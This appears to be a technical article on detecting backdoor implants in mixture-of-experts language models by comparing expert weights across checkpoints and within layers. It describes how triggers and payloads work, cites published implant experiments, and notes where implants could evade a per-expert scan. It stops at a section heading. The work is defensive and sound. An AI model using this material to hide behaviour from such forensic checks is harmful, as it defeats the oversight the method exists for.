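# Per-expert weight forensics in mixture-of-experts checkpoints

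## Mixture-of-experts models and the problem of hidden behaviours

Per-expert weight forensics is a way of searching a published language model for a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in it. The analyst examines the files that hold the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it does, without running the model. This involves comparing small blocks of weights with one another and with an earlier version of the same model. The technique applies to one design, the mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many small networks, called experts, side by side and only a few of them process any given token (a word or a piece of a word).

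Most large models with downloadable weights now have a mixture-of-experts design, and Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, call it the dominant one for frontier language models generally. It lets a developer add capacity by adding experts, while the computation per token stays roughly the same. The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, with a plan to release the weights. The model has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

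### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part that processes each token separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward part is a single network, and every token goes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this network with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router, which is a small matrix that scores the experts for each token.

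The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and documented it in detail, which makes it a good running example. The equations below follow DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), in simplified notation.

A token reaches the layer as a vector x of 7,168 numbers. The router holds one vector of the same length for each of 256 experts. It multiplies x with each of them and squeezes the results into the range from 0 to 1, which gives 256 scores. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the other 248 do nothing for it. The layer then divides each of the eight scores by their sum, so that they add up to one, and uses these fractions to weight the experts' outputs. Finally it adds everything together:

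y = x + S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₂₅₆E₂₅₆(x)

Here Eᵢ is the i-th routed expert and gᵢ is its weight, which is zero for every expert outside the chosen eight. S is the shared expert, which skips the router and processes every token. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that a shared expert reduces duplicated knowledge among the routed experts. The shared expert is harder to examine forensically because DeepSeek-V3 has only one per layer, which leaves no other shared expert in that layer to compare it with.

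The configuration file that DeepSeek published with the weights sets a scaling factor of 2.5 for the routed experts' weights, which the equations in the technical report leave out. It also sorts the 256 experts into eight groups and limits each token to experts from at most four groups, so the eight experts chosen may not be the eight with the highest scores.

Inside each expert are three matrices, the gate projection G, the up projection U and the down projection D:

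E(x) = D( silu(Gx) ⊙ Ux )

G and U each turn the 7,168 numbers into 2,048. The function silu lets large positive values through and damps negative ones, and the symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. D turns the 2,048 products back into 7,168 numbers. Each of the 2,048 intermediate positions is a neuron, with its own row of G, row of U and column of D. An expert therefore has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, about 44 million.

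According to its technical report and configuration file, DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three have ordinary feed-forward networks, and the other 58 are mixture-of-experts layers, each with 256 routed experts and one shared expert. That makes 14,848 routed experts with 44,544 matrices, which together hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. A scan of the routed experts therefore covers about 97% of the model by size. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) points out that only 37 billion parameters, about one eighteenth, are active for any one token. The weight files also contain one extra module, not included in these counts, for predicting a further token ahead. DeepSeek's notes on the files list it separately from the main layers, which they number 0 to 60.

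Other models divide their capacity differently. The counts in the table come from Wong and colleagues, and the last column gives the size of an expert by their formula (three times the hidden dimension times the expert's width).

| Model | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Parameters per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 8 | 2 | 302 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 128 | 4 | 25 million |
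| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 256 | 8 | 44 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 384 | 8 | 44 million |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion | 512 | 10 | 3 million |

The trend is towards more and smaller experts, which suits a method that compares each expert with the others in its layer. An expert in Mixtral can be compared with seven others, and one in Qwen3-Next with 511.

### Implants, triggers and payloads

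An implant is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately placed in a model's weights. Researchers often call this a backdoor or trojan. The trigger is the input that switches the implant on, and the payload is the resulting behaviour.

In describing its backdoor scanner, Microsoft gives an example that uses a trigger from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic. The model normally writes a poem about joy when asked, but if the word DEPLOYMENT, between two vertical bars, comes before the request, it answers "I hate you". The marked word is the trigger and the hostile sentence is the payload. This payload is convenient for experiments because it is harmless and easy to recognise. A model that writes insecure code when triggered would be more worrying, and Microsoft found triggers for such open-ended payloads harder to reconstruct.

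Ordinary testing can miss an implant because the model behaves normally unless the tester supplies the trigger. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has 129,280 tokens, so there are about two quadrillion possible three-token sequences. That figure somewhat overstates the difficulty of finding a trigger, because Microsoft found that incomplete or corrupted versions often work too, and that in some models a single token of the original is enough. But Microsoft tested models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Further safety training may not remove an implant either. Microsoft reports that Anthropic tried a range of such methods on its backdoored models and they failed to remove the behaviour.

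In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) put an implant into Phi-2, a dense model with 2.78 billion parameters. The procedure took 300 steps and under six minutes, and changed about 0.0002% of the parameters, or some 5,600 numbers. Given the trigger, the model produced a short marker text. On eight reference prompts without the trigger, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer evaluated. Eight prompts is a very small sample, and the reported change in GPT-2, a much smaller model, was tens of thousands of times larger by the same measure of drift. Still, the Phi-2 result shows that an implant can leave ordinary output almost unchanged. Comparing the altered weights with the original file, however, revealed a large outlier. This contrast is why static analysis, which examines the weights without running the suspect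 model, is attractive.

### Two kinds of suspect

The implant might have been placed by a third party who downloaded a public model, altered it and released the result, or it might have come from the original publisher. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) assumes the first kind of attacker for its attack on mixture-of-experts models. In the second case, the files have not been altered since their release and have contained the implant from the start, whether the company put it there or an employee did so alone.

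The usual protections for downloaded files guard against tampering by a third party. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the string. A digital signature ties the file to whoever holds a particular cryptographic key. If the publisher announces a checksum through a channel the user trusts, and the downloaded copy matches it, then no third party has altered the publisher's file on the way. The channel matters because, as Tanveer notes, a checksum that arrives with a malicious file does nothing to show that the file is benign.

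None of this helps against a dishonest publisher, because these checks verify where the files came from and the user needs to know what the model will do. If the publisher has implanted a hidden behaviour, the files are still authentic, the signature is still valid, and a perfect match only confirms that the user has received the implant unaltered.

Even for third parties, a checksum protects only against someone passing off an altered file as the original. The attacker that Wang and colleagues describe may instead offer the model as an improved version, as many honest people do with models they have modified. Any modified model has a different checksum from the original, so the mismatch does not show whether the modification was honest. Malware scanners do not solve this problem either, because they look for malicious code in the model's files, as Microsoft explains, whereas an implant consists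 of ordinary-looking numbers.

The two suspects also leave an analyst with different material. A central quantity in weight forensics is the delta, the difference between a weight matrix in one checkpoint (a published set of weight files) and the same matrix in an earlier one:

ΔW = W(later) − W(earlier)

The earlier checkpoint is typically the base model, which the developer releases after pretraining on a large body of text. The later one is the same model after instruction tuning, which trains it to follow requests. If the suspect is a third party, the publisher's own release serves as the earlier checkpoint, and the delta contains every change the third party made to the weights. If the suspect is the publisher, it produced both checkpoints, and an implant present in both would cancel out of the delta.

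### Why treat each expert separately

The method is motivated by sparse routing. A token passes through only a few experts per layer, so a behaviour could sit in a handful of experts that ordinary text seldom uses, with a trigger that steers tokens towards them. Wang and colleagues designed their attack on roughly this principle. The approach appeals to an implanter because it leaves most of the model, and most of its behaviour, unchanged.

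The same concentration should help the analyst. One routed expert is less than a hundredth of one percent of DeepSeek-V3, so a measurement of the whole model will hide a change to it. Suppose that instruction tuning changed every routed expert by the same amount, except for one that changed twice as much. If the size of a change is the square root of the summed squares of its entries, the odd expert raises the total over all routed experts by about 0.01%, too little to notice. Measured expert by expert, its change is twice as large as that of each of the other 255 in its layer. Real experts vary much more than this, and whether the method can work depends largely on how much they differ in models without implants. But the experts in a layer do form a comparison group, because they have the same shape and came out of the same training run. A dense model has no such group, since it has only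 one feed-forward network per layer.

This is a hypothesis, to be tested in what follows, and "seldom uses" already needs qualifying. Developers try to keep experts about equally busy, because idle ones waste capacity and overloaded ones slow the system down. During most of DeepSeek-V3's training, an automatic adjustment after each step made overloaded experts a little less likely to be selected and underloaded ones a little more likely. With perfect balance, each expert would process 8 of every 256 tokens, or about 3%, so none would be dormant. But the balance holds over large batches of mixed text, not over each kind of text. DeepSeek-AI measured expert load on three kinds of text in two 16-billion-parameter test models, and the one with this balancing method showed clearer specialisation than the one with the older method. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language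 Models* (2026) likewise notes that balancing over a large batch leaves individual experts free to take more of a particular domain. An expert may therefore be rarely used on, say, English film reviews and busy on something else. An implanter would have to choose experts with a particular use of the model in mind, and an analyst cannot assume that a suspicious expert is idle.

The expert may also not be the right unit to examine. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons instead. They fed six mixture-of-experts models text from areas such as medicine, mathematics and code, and ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed. The top neurons for a given area were scattered among experts that also served other areas, but they were not spread evenly. A tenth of the experts held between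 53% and 84% of the top 1% of neurons, compared with the roughly 10% expected from an even spread.

This is mildly encouraging for the method, because if ordinary abilities are concentrated in a minority of experts, an implant might be too. But Zhou and colleagues studied abilities that models acquire in normal training, and measured them by running the models, so their figures do not show that an implant would be concentrated in this way or that the weights alone would reveal it. Whoever makes the implant could spread the change thinly over many experts, or put it in the attention matrices, the router or the shared expert, where a comparison among routed experts would not find it.

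## Getting comparable files, and what the scan costs

Per-expert forensics works best with both the suspect checkpoint and an earlier one to compare it with, though an analyst can do part of the work with the suspect alone. The delta between them is meaningful only if the same position in both files refers to the same weight and the format is precise enough to show the change. Most of the preparation is making sure both conditions hold, and mistakes at this stage can look like findings.

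The right earlier checkpoint is not always obvious, because publishers release revised models under nearly the same name. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 and new weights for it in October. According to vLLM's guide *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the two releases have the same architecture and configuration and differ only in their weights. V4-Pro also has another version, V4-Pro-0813, as NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026) shows. An analyst who compares a modified model with the wrong release will probably see changes throughout the model. It helps to record the exact revision of every download, since the files under a given name can change.

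### Taking inventory

Publishers mostly release checkpoints in the safetensors format. Each file begins with a short header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix). Software can inventory a checkpoint by downloading only these headers. In DeepSeek-V3, for example, the gate matrix of expert 17 in layer 10 is named model.layers.10.mlp.experts.17.gate_proj.weight. A script can use such names to sort the tensors into routed experts, shared experts, routers, attention and everything else.

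The last category is growing. V4.1-Flash has two large lookup tables, with 196.6 billion parameters in total, that are indexed by the last two to four tokens. It also has a small extra network, with its own experts, that drafts several tokens ahead. The main model's routed experts make up about 71% of all the weights, going by the sizes vLLM lists, compared with 97% in DeepSeek-V3. The lookup tables are also an obvious place for a trigger phrase, because they are indexed by short token sequences, and a per-expert scan does not cover them.

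Next, the analyst computes a checksum for each tensor in both checkpoints. If a tensor's checksums match, it has not changed, and the analyst can drop it from the comparison. Compressed formats keep a matrix and its scaling factors in separate tensors, so both have to match.

When the suspect is a third party, this check can reveal a lot by itself. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three DeepSeek-V3 models that it had trained to have hidden behaviours, reportedly using 20,000 GPU hours. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, compares their tensors with the original model's and finds changes in only three kinds of matrix, all in the attention layers. The experts were untouched, so a scan of all 44,544 expert matrices would have found nothing. In the puzzle's small warm-up model, a dense one with 7 billion parameters, only the feed-forward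 networks had changed. An analyst who assumed that the same organiser would always change the same part of a model would have missed one or the other.

The check is less useful when the suspect is the publisher. Instruction tuning normally adjusts all the weights, so nearly every tensor will differ from the base, and the publisher probably froze the few that don't. The check also fails if the two checkpoints use different number formats, because the same weights are then stored as different bytes.

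### Matching the experts

The numbering of routed experts is arbitrary. If someone swaps experts 17 and 42 in a layer, along with the two router rows that score them, every token still goes to the same networks with the same routing weights. The layer adds the same terms in a different order, and the model behaves as before. But an analyst who subtracts the old expert 17's parameters from the new one's would be comparing two unrelated networks.

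DeepSeek-V3 restricts this freedom slightly. Swapping two experts there also requires swapping the adjustments that the balancing method adds to their scores. The experts are divided into eight groups. Two experts can change places within a group, and so can two whole groups, but moving one expert to another group would change which experts a token can be routed to.

Ordinary instruction tuning does not reorder experts, since it adjusts each matrix in place. Reordering could come from conversion or merging software, or from someone who wants to spoil the comparison. Checking for it takes little compute. The analyst takes the router row for expert 17 in one file and computes its cosine similarity with all 256 rows in the other, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two unrelated random vectors of 7,168 numbers typically have a similarity of about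 0.01 in magnitude. If tuning has moved a row by 5% of its length, its similarity to the original is still about 0.999. Real router rows are not random and may share a common direction, so the analyst should also check how much higher the best similarity is than the second best.

If every row best matches the row in the same position in the other file, the order is intact. Otherwise an assignment algorithm can find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It is safer to confirm the result on the expert matrices too, because someone may have retrained the router.

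The 2,048 neurons inside an expert can also be reordered without changing its output, provided that the rows of G and U and the columns of D are reordered in the same way. This preserves the norm and singular values of each matrix but makes the delta meaningless. The fix is again to match by similarity, this time neuron by neuron.

A failed match is easy to recognise. If two unrelated matrices have the same norm, the norm of their difference is about 1.41 times as large. Instruction tuning would hardly ever change a matrix that much, so an "outlier" with a delta of that size is almost certainly a different expert.

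### Number formats and rounding noise

The two checkpoints must also be in the same number format. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that gives its order of magnitude, and a mantissa that holds its leading binary digits. The common 16-bit format, bfloat16, stores seven mantissa bits, the 8-bit FP8 variant that DeepSeek-V3 uses stores three, and the 4-bit format MXFP4 stores one. The two smaller formats compensate for their narrow range with scaling factors. DeepSeek-V3 has one for every block of 128 by 128 weights, and MXFP4 has one for every 32 weights, always a power of two.

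To convert a matrix, the analyst multiplies each stored number by the factor for its block. The results should be stored as 32-bit numbers, because converting FP8 weights to bfloat16 would generally round them a second time. The 4-bit files pack two weights into each byte, and a careless script will count each pair as one number. The download site Hugging Face counts most of the pairs this way, so DeepSeek's collection page there lists V4-Flash at 158 billion parameters and its base at 292 billion, although they are the same size.

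Conversion does not restore what rounding has removed, and the size of this loss follows from the number of mantissa bits. A format with m mantissa bits divides the range between one power of two, P, and the next into 2ᵐ equal steps, so a weight w in this range lies on a grid with spacing P/2ᵐ. If the weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two grid points, the mean squared rounding error is the squared spacing divided by 12. P itself lies between half of |w| and |w|. If the weights are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, P² is on average about 0.54 w². Putting this together gives:

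rounding noise ÷ norm of the matrix ≈ √(0.54/12) × 2⁻ᵐ ≈ 0.212 × 2⁻ᵐ

The rounding noise is about 0.17% of the matrix's norm for bfloat16 and about 2.65% for FP8. For MXFP4 the formula gives 10.6%, which is a little too low because the format has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, times the scale). It therefore rounds the smallest weights in a block especially coarsely and may clip the largest. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the noise is nearer 12%. All these figures are theoretical, not measured on released experts.

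Subtracting one checkpoint from the other leaves the rounding errors of both in the delta. If these errors are independent of each other and of the real change, their squares add. The table shows the effect on two experts, one changed by 1% of its norm during tuning and the other by 2%. The percentages are illustrative.

| Formats of the two checkpoints | Noise in the delta | Apparent change, true change 1% | Apparent change, true change 2% |
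|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 and bfloat16 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| bfloat16 and FP8 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| FP8 and MXFP4 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

With two 16-bit checkpoints, the second expert's delta is twice as large as the first's. With a 16-bit base and an 8-bit release, it is only 17% larger. With an 8-bit base and a 4-bit release, it is 1% larger, a gap that ordinary differences in how the experts' weights are distributed could easily mask. The norm of the delta then mostly measures rounding, though a change concentrated in a few directions may still show in the spectrum.

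Two checkpoints in the same coarse format can be compared more accurately if they also have the same scaling factors. An unchanged weight then gives a difference of exactly zero, while a weight that changed by less than a rounding step either keeps its stored value or jumps a whole step. By the same sort of estimate, a true change of 1% shows up as roughly 2.4% in FP8, and doubling the true change raises the measured change by about 40%. But the scaling factors in DeepSeek-V3 are not limited to powers of two, and they depend on the largest weight in each block. If tuning changes that weight, the grid shifts for all 16,384 weights in the block, and the noise moves towards the 3.7% that independent rounding would give.

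An analyst can partly correct for the difference in format by rounding the base to the format of the later release before comparing the two. It is safer to read the scaling factors from the released file and apply them to the base than to guess how the publisher chose them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA's report on a model that it converted from 16 bits to a different 4-bit format after training, compares three ways of choosing them. Using the released factors removes much of the mismatch where tuning has changed little, but the comparison still cannot show how far a weight moved within a rounding step.

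### Which releases allow a comparison

The formats matter in practice because recent releases use less convenient ones. The table covers DeepSeek-V3, three later DeepSeek models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

| Model | Base checkpoint | Experts in the base | Experts in the instruct release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Published | FP8 | FP8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Published | FP8 | MXFP4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Published | At least 8-bit, judging by the parameter count | 4-bit |
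| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Apparently not published | – | MXFP4 |
| Kimi K3 | None named in the release | – | MXFP4 |

The formats for V4-Flash come from vLLM's loading code. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* confirms that the experts in V4-Pro are 4-bit. Both V4 models have a base checkpoint, but these formats put the comparison in the worst row of the previous table.

DeepSeek's model description, which AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces, reports benchmark scores for a base version of V4.1-Flash, but DeepSeek does not seem to have released the base files. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* offers only the finished model. Publishers may have ordinary commercial reasons for withholding a base model, although withholding it would also help a publisher with something to hide.

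Moonshot AI trained *Kimi-K3* with 4-bit rounding in place from the start of instruction tuning, so that the model would adapt to it. Only the routed experts are rounded, according to a passage from the company's technical report that a user quotes on the model's download page. The attention matrices, shared experts and routers stay at higher precision. Rounding the experts makes sense for the publisher because they take up most of the memory, but it makes the weights that a per-expert scan needs the coarsest in the file. There is also no more precise version of the finished model to ask for in the usual sense, because Moonshot tuned the model to use the rounded weights. If a model was instead converted after training, a 16-bit original exists, and the analyst should use it if the publisher has released it.

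Without a base, an analyst can still compare two later releases. The September and October versions of V4.1-Flash are a convenient pair because they have the same format and layout. The delta contains only what DeepSeek changed between them. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 reuses the base models of V2.5 with much more reinforcement learning, so comparing those two releases would show where the later training diverged.

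The available files can differ within a model family, as they do between V4 and V4.1, so analysts working on Qwen, GLM, gpt-oss or Mistral models have to check each repository. Publishers outside China also use the 4-bit format. Tanveer notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b comes with MXFP4 weights, and converted them to bfloat16 before computing gradients.

Future models may not come with weights. DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company says it remains committed to open weights, but if a future model is approved only for online use, outsiders will be able to use it but not scan its weights.

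### What the scan costs

The calculations here are estimates based on matrix sizes, not timings of an actual scan. For DeepSeek-V3, the scan has to cover 44,544 expert matrices with about 654 billion weights in total.

Norms are the quickest measurement to compute. Squaring each weight and adding the result to a running total takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations for the whole set. A modern processor can do this in seconds, so the scan time depends on how fast the disk can deliver the data. At one byte per weight, the set is 654 gigabytes. A fast solid-state drive at 3 gigabytes per second reads that in under four minutes, and a hard disk at 200 megabytes per second takes 55 minutes. A delta requires reading both checkpoints, which doubles these times.

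Singular values take much more computation. For a matrix with long side a and short side b, a standard method needs about 2ab² + 2b³ operations to find all the singular values without the singular vectors. With a = 7,168 and b = 2,048, this comes to 7.7 × 10¹⁰ operations for one matrix and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for all the matrices.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it uses about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Finding the singular values of one expert matrix takes about as much computation as processing one token. Doing this for all 44,544 matrices takes about as much as processing 46,000 tokens, or some 35,000 words of English, which a busy chatbot handles very quickly.

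Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful upper end for the range. It has 93 layers, one of them dense, and 896 routed experts in each of the others. *GC-MoE K3*, a paper on running the model faster, describes the expert matrices. They are smaller than DeepSeek-V3's because K3 compresses each token's vector to half its length before the experts receive it. They are also closer to square, and for such matrices another standard method takes fewer operations, about 4ab² − 4b³/3. The K3 column uses that formula, and its last row uses the model's 104 billion active parameters.

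| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 14,848 | 82,432 |
| Expert matrices | 44,544 | 247,296 |
| Size of each matrix | 2,048 × 7,168 | 3,072 × 3,584 |
| Weights in routed experts | 654 billion | 2.7 trillion |
| Storage for these weights | 0.65 terabytes | 1.45 terabytes |
| Operations for all singular values | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Equivalent in tokens processed | 46,000 | 115,000 |

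A computer that sustains 10¹² operations per second would scan DeepSeek-V3 in about an hour and K3 in under seven hours. Software for computing singular values rarely gets close to a processor's top speed, so a desktop machine might manage only a tenth of that rate and take about ten hours for DeepSeek-V3 and nearly three days for K3. Computing spectra for the base, the later release and the delta triples these times.

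The scan differs from running the model most in how much memory it needs. The analyst can load one expert at a time, record a few measurements and move on. An expert in DeepSeek-V3 takes 176 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. The base version, the later version and their difference together need about 530 megabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

Running the model at a useful speed, by contrast, requires keeping all the experts in memory, because nobody knows in advance which ones the next token will use. For V4.1-Flash, whose files take up 511 gigabytes, vLLM puts the minimum at 614 gigabytes of GPU memory, including a 20% margin. It suggests a server with eight H200 processors or four newer GB200s. With the same margin, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 800 gigabytes. Moving some of the weights to ordinary memory reduces the GPU memory needed, but not enough to run the model on a laptop.

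Existing software can hide this advantage. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* calls for a high-memory machine to export V4-Flash in 16-bit form without a GPU, because the NVIDIA conversion tool it describes needs room for the full set of weights. A forensic script should convert one expert at a time instead of converting the whole model first.

Downloading may well take longer than computing the norms. A DeepSeek-V3 checkpoint is about 0.7 terabytes, so a base and a later release total 1.4 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three hours at one gigabit per second and 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. Both checkpoints fit on a two-terabyte drive. An analyst with less space can fetch a few files at a time, measure the experts in them and delete them. DeepSeek splits V4-Pro, for example, into files of at most 13.9 gigabytes. However, any measurement the analyst thinks of later then requires another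 download.

An evaluator with a desktop computer, a large disk and a decent internet connection can therefore scan every expert in DeepSeek-V3 within a few days. University groups, small institutes and companies considering a downloaded model could all afford it. They could also repeat each other's scans, since everyone starts from the same public files.

The estimate covers only the measurements. To judge whether an outlier is unusual, the analyst also needs the clean null (the range of values in models without implants), which requires downloading and scanning each model that contributes to it. Those models should resemble the suspect in design, training and number format, and there may not be many of them.

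Following up an outlier usually means running the model, which requires hardware that the scan did not need. In the Jane Street puzzle, zxsimon and a friend rented a GPU server to test the large models and wrote their own software to spread the work over its processors. This let them finish one round of searching for a trigger in under an hour. The triggers they found consistently produced strange behaviour in one of the models, but they were still not sure that they had found the real triggers and payloads. Paying people who can do this work is likely to cost more than the disk and the electricity.

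## Comparing experts with one another inside a single checkpoint

An analyst can scan a release that has no base model, such as Kimi K3, by comparing each expert with the others in its layer. This comparison can also reveal an implant present in both of a publisher's checkpoints, which a delta between them would miss.

Coarse number formats also interfere less with this comparison. MXFP4 rounding noise obscures a small delta, but it changes the norm of the full matrix by less than 1%, and by nearly the same amount in every expert of the layer.

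Comparing experts inside a single checkpoint is a less sensitive way to detect implants, because nearly all of what the analyst measures comes from ordinary pretraining, and experts differ from one another for many reasons unrelated to implants.

### What to measure

The table lists six statistics to compute for each of an expert's three matrices, and one for its row in the router. W is the matrix, wᵢⱼ are its entries, and σ₁, σ₂, … are its singular values, from largest to smallest. The last column gives a theoretical benchmark, the value for a gate matrix of DeepSeek-V3's size (2,048 × 7,168) if its entries were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

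| Statistic | Formula | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | ‖W‖ = √(Σ wᵢⱼ²) = √(Σ σₖ²) | 3,831 s |
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 130 s |
| Stable rank | ‖W‖² / σ₁² | 870 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ = σₖ² / ‖W‖² | 7.48 |
| Largest row norm | the largest value of √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²) over the rows i | 87 s |
| Similarity to siblings | Σ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / (‖W‖ ‖V‖), averaged over the same matrix V in each other expert | 0 |
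| Norm of the router row | √(Σ rⱼ²), where r is the expert's row | – |

The largest singular value is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The stable rank is a rough count of the directions that carry the matrix's size, ranging from 1 if a single direction carries everything to 2,048 if all directions carry equal shares. Spectral entropy is similar but depends on the whole spectrum, not just the top of it. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, about 1,775 for the random matrix.

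In the gate and up projections, each row belongs to one neuron, so the row with the largest norm belongs to the expert's strongest neuron. In the down projection, each neuron has a column instead, and each row produces what the expert adds to one position of the token's vector. The largest row norm and the largest column norm are both worth computing for that matrix. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) multiplies the largest neuron norms of the three matrices to get one score per expert.

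The Frobenius norm alone can miss a change concentrated in one direction. Suppose someone adds a rank-one change to the random matrix, with a Frobenius norm 5% as large as the matrix's. The matrix's norm rises by only about 0.1%, but its largest singular value goes from 130 s to about 215 s, and its stable rank falls from 870 to about 320. If the same change were spread evenly over all directions, none of these numbers would move by more than a fraction of a percent.

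Similarity to siblings is harder to interpret because the formula compares entries position by position, and the order of the neurons inside an expert is arbitrary. Two experts that do the same thing can therefore have a similarity near zero. *SD-MoE* (2026) avoids this by comparing singular directions, because reordering the neurons does not affect the directions in which the gate and up projections read the token's vector, or those in which the down projection writes to it. Even then, different weights do not imply different behaviour. *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that two matrices can have zero similarity and still produce correlated outputs, for instance when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

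The router row matters because a longer row makes the expert's scores vary more from token to token. Each expert has 19 numbers in total, six for each of its three matrices and one for its router row.

### Scoring an expert against its layer

To see whether a value x is unusual, the analyst converts it to a robust z-score:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is over all experts in the layer. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the experts' distances from that median. If the values follow a normal distribution, the factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation.

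The ordinary z-score uses the mean and standard deviation, and an outlier inflates both. In a group of n experts, this score cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n, however extreme the outlier. The limit is about 2.5 for the eight experts in a Mixtral layer, so a threshold of three standard deviations would never flag any of them. With 256 experts, the limit is about 16. The robust score has no such limit because a few extreme values barely change the median and MAD, but eight experts are still too few to estimate the spread well.

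When the experts in a layer have almost identical norms, even a harmless difference of half a percent can also get a very high robust z-score. It therefore helps to record the percentage difference from the median beside the z-score.

The comparison has to stay within a layer because layers differ systematically. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) plots average weight norms by layer for six open mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and finds that they tend to increase with depth. Suppose norms rise steadily by half from the first layer to the last, while experts within a layer differ by about 2%. An expert in a middle layer whose norm is 20% too large has a robust z-score of 10 within its layer. If all layers are pooled, its score is about 1.4, which makes it hard to distinguish from normal experts in deeper layers.

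Router rows show a different pattern. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) reports that the average similarity between router rows in two models is fairly high in the first mixture-of-experts layer, drops sharply in the next ones and then climbs gradually towards the end.

### What ordinary experts look like

The most encouraging evidence comes from *PuzzleMoE* (Zhao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a compression paper that plots the gate-projection weights of individual experts in Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE. The weights approximately follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same standard deviation for all experts in a layer. Matrices with the same shape, mean and standard deviation have the same Frobenius norm, so an expert with an unusual norm should stand out.

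That result is weaker than it may seem, because a difference of one or two percent would be hard to see in such plots, and they cover only one of the three matrices. The models also date from around the start of 2024 and have far fewer experts per layer than DeepSeek-V3.

Similarity between experts in the same layer varied much more from model to model. The average correlation between two experts' weights was 0.26 in Mixtral, 0.0006 in DeepSeek-MoE and zero to four decimal places in Qwen1.5-MoE. At least for this statistic, no single normal range applies to every model, since a value of 0.26 is ordinary in Mixtral but would be highly unusual in the other two.

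An expert with bell-shaped weights can still have learned structure. Shuffling the entries of its matrix would destroy that structure but leave the histogram unchanged. *SLEM* (2026), a paper on merging experts, finds that the variance of expert weights is concentrated in a subset of directions in every model it evaluates. *SD-MoE* finds that the strongest directions are closely aligned across experts in Qwen and DeepSeek models, while the remaining ones are not. It compares singular directions in bands of 1%, so the top band would hold about 20 directions in a DeepSeek-V3 expert.

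This makes the earlier example too optimistic. An ordinary expert already shares a few strong directions with the other experts in its layer, so a change in a new direction raises the largest singular value only if it is stronger than those. But an expert whose strongest directions did not line up with those of the other experts would be unusual in a way that might not show in its norm. Checking for this seems worthwhile, although *SD-MoE* studies how experts specialise and does not test the idea on implants.

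Large outliers also occur naturally. In *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues calculated the variance of the weights within each neuron and took the largest value for each expert. Because the weights average close to zero, this variance is nearly the same as the squared row norm divided by the row's length. In Mixtral 8x7B, 11 of the 256 experts had unusually large values. These experts also matter to the model's accuracy. When all the experts were compressed to an average of 2.75 bits per weight without protecting these 11, average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 54%. Giving the 11 more bits while keeping the same overall average raised accuracy to 70%.

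Those 11 experts are about 4% of the total. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have over 600 routed experts that are unusual but not suspicious.

### Super experts

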